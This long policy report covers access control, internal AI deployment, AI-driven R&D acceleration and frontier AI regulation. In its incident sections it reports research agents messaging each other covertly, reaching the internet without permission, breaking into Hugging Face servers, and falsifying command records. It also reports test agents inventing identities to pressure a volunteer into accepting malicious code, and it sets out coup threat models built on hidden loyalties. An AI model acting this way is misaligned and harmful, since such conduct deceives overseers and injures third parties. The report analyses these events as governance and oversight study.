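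A Senate bill introduced in January would require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the executive branch has adopted a policy for federally funded science, but only Congress can extend screening requirements to everyone else. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have similar initiatives. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep access to the American market.

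AI also makes screening harder, because a model may design a sequence that does something dangerous without resembling anything on a screening list. The US standard was due to change on 13 October 2026 to cover sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. Eleven days earlier, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the promised guidance. Under the new standard, suppliers are meant to judge a sequence's function, which Feldman and colleagues say nobody can do reliably. Screening software has improved somewhat, and the Frontier Model Forum cites tests in which upgraded versions caught some sequences that AI had redesigned.

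Screening by suppliers also misses anyone who prints DNA in their own laboratory, and it protects only against biological threats. An attacker could immediately use the output of a specialised model for finding software flaws.

### Whether general models will overtake specialised ones

Specialised models might be a temporary problem. Sandbrink suggested that language models trained further on biological data could become the most powerful design tools. Cybersecurity offers a precedent, since Mythos Preview became very good at finding software flaws through general skill with code. If biology went the same way, the most dangerous abilities would again be in models controlled by large companies that test them and can refuse customers.

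The results from ABC-Bench partly support this forecast. They show general models doing work that once needed a trained biologist, but the benchmark compared them with people, not with specialised models. An agent can follow a well-documented procedure without being able to predict the effect of a mutation as well as Evo 2 does. Large developers' main advantage is computation, which may matter less in a field short of good data, though they could ease that shortage by buying data or working with drug companies.

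Even if general models overtook specialised ones, their developers would regain control only over abilities that published tools lacked, because Evo 2 and its successors would still be online. Some general models that are strong in biology might also be open. The Frontier Model Forum's own example of recent progress, a new hypothesis about cancer cells, came from Gemma, a family of models whose weights Google publishes.

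## AI that its developer uses itself, or that acts on its own

Access control could still fail to prevent harm even if nobody stole a developer's weights, imitated its model or published an equal one, and its staff vetted every customer. This is because access control treats the model as a tool and the customer as the source of danger. A tool does nothing until somebody uses it, so a supplier that chooses its customers well has dealt with most of the risk. That reasoning, the fourth condition for access control, fails if the developer itself is the user who poses the danger, or if the system acts on its own and takes harmful steps that no user asked for.

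### The developer as the main user

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own AI systems inside the company, whether or not it also releases them to the public. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to appear inside companies first, and some never to be released. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. The start-up Safe Superintelligence says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, so it will probably not release any earlier system.

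The main reason for a developer to keep a system for its own use is that the system might do AI research. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive workers. Stix and colleagues imagine a company going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, and think the gains could be much larger than the income from selling access. Selling access would also give rivals the same help with research.

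An AI system that speeds up research lengthens the lag between companies if only its developer can use it, but shortens the lag if everyone can buy it. Suppose a company is four months ahead of a rival at the ordinary pace of progress. If an internal system doubles the leader's pace and the rival's stays the same, the leader will be 16 months of ordinary progress ahead after a year. If the system doubles the rival's pace too, the gap stays at four months of ordinary progress, but the rival can cover it in two months.

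The lead would grow more slowly if the extra research needed experiments, since all the automated researchers would have to share the same chips. It also isn't clear that progress would keep accelerating. Better models speed up research, but each further improvement may be harder to find, and progress keeps accelerating only if the speedup outweighs the added difficulty.

### How much AI research AI already does

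In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's own research and development tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work. No area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

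Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from its own Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that AI may be a poor judge of work that AI produced, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

Even if AI does a large share of the work, progress may not be much faster. In an August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the unpublished version of the report. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above 2 plausible.

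METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed employees and examined data on unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, with much uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Most of the help came from AI assisting researchers, not from AI working alone.

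Several figures are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Estimate of the speed-up | What it is based on |
|---|---|
| 1.7 times | Anthropic's benchmark index, in the report that accompanied its Haiku 5.5 model |
| 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR's analysis of the same index, with newer unreleased models included |
| 1.4 times | METR's analysis with models from all developers included |
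| 12 times | Employees' estimates, in informal polls, of their own productivity with the best internal model |

### The sceptics' reading

The last figure in the table is the least useful, and METR calls the polls very weak evidence. Employees answered with little effort, and one person's gain in productivity is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had made a similar complaint about an earlier Anthropic risk report, which relied on a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it, a point that does not favour the sceptics.

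Thomas Kwa, who works at METR but is giving his own view, argues that producing much more code does not necessarily produce much more research. Suppose researchers spend half their time on code and half on everything else, and need both in fixed proportions. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, a project takes 55% of the time it used to, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would go only twice as fast. This is a good reason not to read the 26% as a measure of progress, but it is a weaker objection to METR's result, which is based on how well the finished models perform.

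That result also has weaknesses. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other tasks. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analysis is done. A company preparing to go public also has some interest in appearing to accelerate, although METR took no payment and reached its own conclusions.

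The evidence for some acceleration is nevertheless fairly good, and it surprised people who had expected little. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi's commentary on the report, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The evidence that the acceleration will continue is much weaker. METR saw no major obstacle in the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

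### What outsiders cannot see

thezvi points out that the acceleration in AI progress becomes clear only when unreleased models are included, because the released ones are also compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models finished training between July and October. Anthropic had written in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

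Even then, the public sees little of it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is hard to dismiss, since secrecy about methods does slow the spread of capabilities. But the measures that keep a capability from outsiders also prevent them from checking how the developer uses it.

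Secrecy would matter most if a developer's leaders, or some of its staff, used the system to take power. Stix and colleagues warn that rapid progress inside one company could let it accumulate power undetected and eventually disrupt democratic institutions. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, makes the fullest case for this danger. People who seize a state have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that could do their work would remove that check. The paper identifies three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that others later use. A small group could also have sole access to unmatched abilities in strategy, persuasion or hacking.

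Strict access control makes the third of these more likely, because it concentrates the ability in one company. It offers little protection against the second, since the person responsible could be an employee. Stix and colleagues give the example of someone who alters the next model's training so that it and later models stay loyal to that person.

No developer is known to have tried to seize power this way, and the argument assumes systems far more capable than those of 2026. A company has no army, and a government that noticed in time could cut off its electricity or arrest its managers. If rivals were only months behind, they would soon have similar abilities. The danger is greatest if a company's internal research extends its lead while outsiders still judge it by its public products, or if the group seizing power already controls part of the state.

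### The Hugging Face incident

The fourth condition can also fail without an ambitious person. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Some of the agents using those models found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, although OpenAI had enabled neither. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams noticed this in late May. The staff who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing. They repaired the affected service, and the company resumed testing.

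On 8 July OpenAI began a round of ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some were impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, went on to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

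OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Agents had already found a way to produce the hidden data, but their reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to check how they had got it. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

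Some agents noted that the attack was wrong and stopped. Others noted that it was outside their task but joined anyway, in one case after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Wijk and colleagues also found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents made the record show a different command from the one they ran. These falsifications were small, but developers rely on such records to find out what their agents have done.

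Hugging Face discovered the intrusion. It announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous agent, and it informed the police without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July over activity inside the company's own network. Staff connected that activity to the intrusion the next day, and OpenAI came forward on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

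Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They had so many long transcripts that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The broad account is still well supported because the victim, the developer and the outside investigators agree on it.

### The British government's tests

Later the same month, something similar happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) with models from two companies. To compare two simulated computer networks that it uses to test hacking skills, AISI ran seven models on them 122 times in total. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions, in 10 of those runs, that went beyond the test and were directed at real people or organisations.

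Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting it, but the volunteer refused. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

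AISI had allowed the agents to use the internet and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so this was not an escape. Some instructions were also faulty and suggested that the task had no legitimate solution, though agents sometimes behaved this way even with correct instructions. AISI cannot yet say whether, or when, the agents reasoned as if the targets were real. The events were also too few, and the conditions too unusual, to show how often agents would do this elsewhere.

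But The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic has described agents leaving their test environments to cheat on tasks.

### Why vetting customers would not have helped

No customer took part in either incident. The model mainly responsible at OpenAI was not for sale, and AISI is the kind of trusted organisation that a vetting scheme would approve. Both organisations were running the tests that access control depends on, and these tests require someone to run dangerous models unrestricted before access to them is restricted. OpenAI reduced its safeguards to learn what its models could do, and therefore which safeguards the public versions would need. AISI did the same to measure the models' full abilities.

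Some protections that OpenAI had built for customers restrain the system regardless of who is using it, and would have helped if OpenAI had applied them to its own use. In a later experiment, its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions. OpenAI also found that its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, which was not running during these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

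Stix and colleagues predicted in 2025 that safeguards would be weaker on AI systems used inside companies, because safeguards can make a model less capable and a company has less reason to protect its reputation with its own staff than with the public. An internal system may also have wider permissions, such as access to the company's computing clusters, its secret methods or the code that trains and monitors its successors.

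Supervision becomes harder as the number of agents grows. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. An automatic monitor there checks every action before the agent takes it. That month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000, though not all of the blocked actions were necessarily dangerous. People can examine very few of the doubtful cases. A second monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human.

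### Older technology, disloyal insiders and laboratory accidents

AI that acts on its own and does research seems different in kind from older dual-use technology. Enriched uranium stays in a locked vault until someone moves it, and it cannot help design a better bomb.

The difference is smaller for research than it first appears, because technology has long contributed to its own improvement. Engineers have used computers to design faster computers for decades. But people still did the thinking, and the need to hire them limited how fast any one company could go. A person still supervises at AL4, but at AL5 that limit would disappear. This would be a difference in kind, with no good parallel among nuclear material, pathogens or encryption.

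AI that acts without a user has closer precedents. A pathogen can escape from a laboratory and spread without anyone intending it. The AISI case resembles such an accident, because researchers were studying something hazardous and their containment did not suit it. Stix and colleagues compared AI with several safety-critical industries and found biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides the most similar, because harm from them can also spread quickly, widely and irreversibly. Rules for those industries apply before anything goes on sale, and they require risk assessments and limit who may handle the material inside the laboratory.

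Unlike a pathogen, an AI agent can respond to a blocked route by looking for another. OpenAI's agents did something close to this when they found new ways to communicate and reach the internet within days of the company repairing the service they had been misusing. They resemble a disloyal employee who uses legitimate access to a system for something the employer never approved. Security departments have long dealt with such people by giving each employee only the permissions the job requires, keeping records that employees cannot alter, and requiring two people to make important changes.

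Those methods suit AI agents too, with some adjustments. An employer rarely faces 700 disloyal employees in one week, whereas copies of one model are likely to share the same fault. The threat of prison does not deter AI agents. But a developer can read much of an agent's reasoning and test the same model thousands of times before trusting it, which no employer can do with a person. Whether or not the agents have goals in the human sense, they kept working towards a result by means that nobody had authorised, so it is misleading to think of them as tools that people use.

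### What the law requires for internal use

Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European laws and proposals and found that most used the word "deploy" in a way that could cover more than public release. Some expressly covered internal use.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of the clearest laws on developers' internal use of their own models. It applies mainly to companies with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must also send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. It does not require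 companies to get permission to use a model internally or limit what they may use it for.

Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but the law defines these incidents narrowly. They include certain events that kill or injure people, catastrophic harm, and a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident, so only the part about deception could apply. The falsified records might qualify, but the law exempts evaluations designed to bring out such deception, and lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test is one.

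In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply mainly to models that a company places on the market. The Act's voluntary Code of Practice goes further in some ways. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess serious risks, including loss of control, throughout a model's life and not only at release, to guard the weights against insiders, and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These commitments could cover a developer's internal use of a model that is on sale in Europe or soon will be. It is much less certain that they cover a research model that its developer never means to sell, such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

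## Governance that does not rest on developers' control of access

A law about how a developer uses its own systems has to apply to the developer itself, because there is no sale or customer to regulate. Some scholars think all rules for the most advanced AI should start with the company that develops it. Other proposals would place checks in the data centres that rent out computing power, in the software that people build around models, or in the hospitals, power grids and laboratories that attackers might target or exploit. None of these proposals depends on a developer turning customers away, but most depend on some other fact about how AI is built.

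### Regulating companies instead of models

Most laws on frontier AI apply once a model's training passes a set amount of computation. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying them instead once a company spends enough on AI research. Its sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. These companies would have duties covering all their frontier work, including how they guard their methods, vet their staff and use unreleased systems. The paper leaves open how strict the duties should be. They could range from regular disclosures alone to licences and continuous inspections, similar to the regulation of nuclear power plants.

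They think training compute is becoming a poor indicator of how dangerous a model is. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI's o1-mini, released the same month, outperformed many leading models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly took less compute to train. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as training. A developer may use one model to write practice material for another, or let a model keep learning after release. It may also use a covered model to find a more efficient design, then train a successor below the threshold.

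A law could instead apply to any model with a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that such a law would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, and the public currently relies on developers to find them.

They compare AI companies to banks. US law regulates banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas it regulates medicines one at a time, because a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory. A developer's systems can also be dangerous in combination. A company might own a very capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model with that knowledge. Each could pass its own tests, and the danger would arise only when someone used them together.

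Regulating the company also makes continual learning easier to deal with. A developer could report at fixed intervals on any new abilities or dangerous tendencies in its systems, so nobody would have to decide when a changing system had become a new model.

The approach assumes dangerous systems come from a few companies with very large budgets. If the cost of training falls sixfold a year, a run that costs $1 billion this year will cost about $170 million next year, and a company that repeats it may never reach the spending trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan are less worried about companies that split their spending among subsidiaries, since courts and regulators already have ways of treating related firms as one. They admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread far behind the frontier, but in that case they recommend a massive investment in protecting infrastructure. Strict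 limits on possessing models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation.

Goemans and colleagues add that requiring companies to be licensed may protect established firms from competition, and that internal safety procedures can become mere paperwork. Ball's own draft of a federal law, Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, is one of the milder proposals. It would require organizations that spend heavily on AI research to disclose how they test for and reduce serious risks. Developers of widely used language models would also have to publish how they intend those models to behave.

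### What triggers the laws of 2026

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already apply to frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk takes effect in January 2027, and most of its other duties take effect a year later, according to National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

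All three state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. California and Illinois impose their heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The EU's law covers general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which tests or a decision by the European Commission can establish. Training with more than 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities. Caputo expects this presumption to matter more in practice than the law's wording suggests, because the EU's AI Office has limited staff and needs a simple way to decide which models to examine.

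These laws would apply differently to a system trained with an efficient new algorithm. If training took 10^24 FLOP, Carlsmith's central estimate for a human lifetime, the state laws would not cover the system, however dangerous it was, because their threshold is 100 times higher. The Commission could still decide to cover it if it was general-purpose and somebody had brought it to the Commission's attention. If developers instead kept using more computation, the state laws would cover more and more models. Analysts cited by Mondaq expect about 30 models to exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Many of those would no longer be at the frontier.

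Continual learning would cause a different problem in Illinois, where developers will have to publish a report whenever they deploy a "new or substantially modified" model. A model that changed slightly every night might become very different without any one change being substantial.

The revenue test would also let a company that spent billions on a research system but sold nothing escape the heaviest duties in California and Illinois. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it. For companies with enough revenue, Illinois goes furthest in regulating internal use. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* explains that large developers will have duties like California's and, from 2028, must also hire independent auditors for annual compliance audits. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

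Congress may replace the state laws. A bill called the FRONTIER Act would adopt much of their approach and add a licensing scheme for companies with very high revenue and AI spending, according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. It would also permanently stop states from enforcing their own versions.

### Oversight of cloud computing

A company that rents out chips can check its customers whether or not the developer of the model does. It could verify their identities, or scan their use of hosted models and keep records only when an automatic filter detects something specific, such as the design of a pathogen. It could also look for unusual bursts of computation. Goemans and colleagues think these methods are most promising in combination. A warning from the filter together with a burst of computation might justify looking at the customer's records, unless the customer was a verified user with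 a legitimate reason for both.

Caputo suggests that cloud companies report any customer they don't trust who uses more computation to run a model than it took to train it. Suppose the model has 40 billion parameters and took 10^24 FLOP to train. Running it takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8 × 10^10 FLOP per token. Fifty attempts at a problem, each 20,000 tokens long, take 8 × 10^16 FLOP. An attacker could work on 1,000 problems this way and use less than a ten-thousandth of the training computation. A threshold low enough to catch this attacker would also catch many ordinary businesses. Caputo also warns that dangerous work may not take enough computation to stand out.

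Privacy law and customers' contracts are further obstacles. A customer who rents bare hardware and runs a private copy of a model may reveal almost nothing about the work to the provider, and the technology to inspect that work without exposing trade secrets is not yet ready.

Cloud oversight depends on dangerous work needing rented chips. It would be useful against an attack that took a large amount of inference, but not against one that used a small model on a home computer. The largest developers own many of their data centres, so they would be overseeing themselves unless an outside body did it.

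### Rules for systems and agents

If a scaffold makes a model much more capable, the company that built the scaffold may be best placed to test the result. Goemans and colleagues would have such companies evaluate their products and add safeguards, much as model developers do now. They would exempt the many products, such as language-learning apps, that add little to the model's capabilities. The model's developer would help by explaining what its own tests covered. The same reasoning applies to a company that puts a language model in a robot, where a wrong answer can cause a physical accident that the developer had no way to test for.

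This approach assumes that a dangerous system has a provider whom regulators can find. Product liability law already gives many providers a reason to be careful. But so many companies build on language models that it is hard to tell which products matter, and a scaffold published online may have no provider.

Rules for agents govern what an AI system may do on someone's behalf. Goemans and colleagues suggest limiting what agents can access, standardizing how they communicate, and giving each one a unique identifier. They also suggest testing agents in groups, since agents that behave well alone may collude or interfere with each other.

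If all the agents' traffic had carried an identifier, investigators might have traced the July attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI immediately. But the agents used unauthorised routes to the internet, which might well have bypassed the identifier. A criminal running a downloaded model also has a strong reason to remove it. Websites could refuse agents without an identifier, but this would protect them only if they could tell such agents from people.

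### Looking for a new bottleneck

Governments like to regulate computing power because few companies have enough of it for frontier training, and because chips are physical objects that officials can count. Kembery adds that the amount of computation gives some warning of what a model will be able to do. If computation became a less useful guide, regulators could look for something else that was scarce.

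One option is to control data, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose with their Biosecurity Data Levels. Governments could also require developers to notify them before training on especially sensitive data. Caputo doubts that data controls would work for general models, which increasingly learn from material generated by other models.

Ideas would be a much worse target for control. The United States has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, so a government could in principle do the same for a powerful algorithm. But officials would have to know which ideas mattered before they spread, and researchers would have to submit their work for review. Caputo thinks this would stifle useful research and invite abuse. Secrecy would also delay others only briefly, since DeepSeek reproduced the approach of OpenAI's o1 within months. He is more open to using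 patent law, under which a government might buy control of a dangerous invention and still reward the inventor.

If no bottleneck were found, regulators would need to understand a much larger field. Caputo suggests that they track the few methods behind most progress instead of every company that uses them, and examine similar models as a group. Governments could offer small developers free tests and a safety certificate that attracts customers or lowers insurance costs. China may be relatively well prepared to oversee this larger field because its Algorithm Registry has tracked a wide range of AI systems since 2021. The British AI Security Institute could struggle if it had to evaluate dozens of frontier developers.

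Transparency can provide an earlier warning, which is useful if someone is ready to act on it. It doesn't prevent harm on its own, and a developer that nobody has heard of will not be transparent. The power to monitor a technology that everyone uses is also open to abuse.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks dangerous abilities will spread and society should prepare for them. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) distinguishes limiting who can build the best current system from preventing anyone from obtaining a particular ability. The second gets harder each year as the cost of that ability falls. Toner imagines a world in which an atomic bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

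She calls the time between frontier models gaining an ability and widely available models matching it an "adaptation buffer", when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare. Restricting access lengthens the buffer by delaying wide availability. Good forecasts also lengthen it, because people can start preparing before any model has the ability. Goemans and colleagues consider forecasting most promising for extra inference, where researchers are starting to find regular patterns, and very difficult where an attacker holds secret data.

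Open-weight models' measured lag of four to seven months leaves little time to fix software flaws. Suppose a restricted model finds a serious flaw in its first month, and the software's maker takes another 90 days to repair it, the deadline normally set by Google's flaw-hunting team, Project Zero. The repair comes out about four months after the model did. If open-weight models catch up in four months, attackers can find the flaw just as the repair arrives, while a seven-month lag gives users three months to install it.

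Many users would not install security fixes in time. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that WannaCry exploited in March 2017, but two months later the attack hit about 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. Some software updates itself within days, so the danger would be greatest for old equipment and for organisations without security staff. Users can also disconnect vulnerable systems. Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo* reports that several governments' websites went offline after security agencies warned of major flaws in PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites.

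Vaccines take longer to develop than a buffer of four to seven months would allow. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine in December, nearly eleven months later. The developers had years of research into related viruses and a great deal of public funding to draw on, and people in many countries still waited another year or more for a dose. The comparison is rough, because the four-to-seven-month figure comes from tests of hacking and the lag may be longer or shorter in biology. But factories, trial networks and drugs that work against many viruses have to exist before the buffer begins. A government could do more within a few months with masks, disease monitoring and the screening of DNA orders.

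The value of a delay depends on how the time is used, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that once everyone has some ability, the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year until defences are ready, and the defences take three years to build. If work starts on the day the ability spreads, the total risk is 1 − 0.98^3, or 5.9%. A six-month restriction reduces this to 4.9% if work starts when the restriction does. If work starts only when the restriction ends, the total risk is still 5.9%, but the period of risk begins six months later. If a forecast allowed work to begin a year before the restriction, the total risk would fall to 3.0%.

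Toner doesn't claim that adaptation will always be fast enough. A new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, and the buffer would be over before anyone noticed it. Several new threats might also arrive at once. She also limits her argument to misuse, because people have no experience adapting to AI systems that are more capable than humans and act against them.

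### Resilience and restriction

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argues that governments should do more to reduce the harm an AI ability causes once people have it. Some measures help society avoid a harmful use, some defend against it, and others repair the damage. For instance, if criminals planned to attack a hospital's computers, the threat of prosecution might deter them, up-to-date software might keep them out, and backups would let the hospital recover. The paper defines resilience as the capacity to adapt in this way.

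Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and make resilience the main defence against misuse. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as a general-purpose technology that will change the economy gradually, because companies need time to build products and reorganise their work. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they concede that slow adoption offers no protection from attackers, who don't have to reorganise a company to do harm. The risk of misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society can respond.

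Kapoor and Narayanan consider non-proliferation brittle because it depends on a single barrier. If rivals are only months behind, a government that wants to keep an ability rare has to restrict published weights, then paid access to hosted models, and perhaps what researchers may publish. Each step burdens people who have done nothing wrong. One discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat all these restrictions, and a country that had relied on them would have few other defences.

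Their best evidence comes from cybersecurity. For years, automated tools such as fuzzers, which bombard a program with unusual inputs, have found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download these tools, but they have mostly helped defenders, who know their own software better than attackers do. Still, during the transition to a connected world, early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers brought down major websites.

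The case for restriction is strongest where the harm is irreversible and there is no good defence. A hospital can restore its files after a cyberattack, but deaths from an engineered pandemic are permanent, and a vaccine takes much longer to develop than a software patch. Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, which is why Dario Amodei considers open-weight models harder to keep safe, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). In Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, a researcher describes asking a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus. The model gave instructions, though this doesn't show that they would have worked.

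Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can make the first three harder to obtain, whichever model the attacker uses. This is a good argument for doing so immediately. It is a weaker argument against restricting models, because better AI could supply some of the skill and governments have been slow to act, as Kapoor and Narayanan admit. Building this kind of resilience takes new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies. The US government is not good at that, but it can restrict a handful of companies with an executive order.

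But restrictions also hinder defence. After frontier models refused to help, Hugging Face's staff finished analysing the July attack with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model they could run on their own servers, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Supporters of open models argue in an industry letter, published by Microsoft (2026) in August, that defenders need abilities comparable to the attackers' and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. The companies calling for caution also stand to gain from it. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warns that rules on open models could protect the largest developers from competition.

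In practice, the two sides agree on a good deal. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release can give defenders time, and Toner wants open versions of frontier models released only after a delay. Anthropic joined Nvidia in July in opposing blanket bans on open-weight models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). The harder disagreement is whether a government may forbid publishing a particular model that could help cause a catastrophe. As thezvi points out, no law can let everyone publish any model they like and also prevent such catastrophes.

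A temporary ban seems easier to justify for biology than for most cyber abilities. Defenders of software need the same tools as attackers and can use them within weeks, so a long delay may do them more harm than good. A model that helps people make pathogens offers the public much less immediate protection, and one attack could kill millions. But the ban would achieve little unless governments used the time to make DNA screening compulsory and prepare for outbreaks.

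### Trading legal protection for open weights

The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, has proposed making open releases predictable. Its 2026 memo, by Gupta, Fuller and Speer, starts from leading developers' wish to cooperate on security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. Competition law makes the developers' lawyers nervous about cooperating, and Just Security reports that the developers' employees often cite this as a central reason the companies don't cooperate more.

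Under the proposal, Congress would protect this cooperation from antitrust claims. Companies that used the protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests. Gupta and colleagues mainly want to reduce dependence on Chinese models, which accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. They cite a US government evaluation in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American models.

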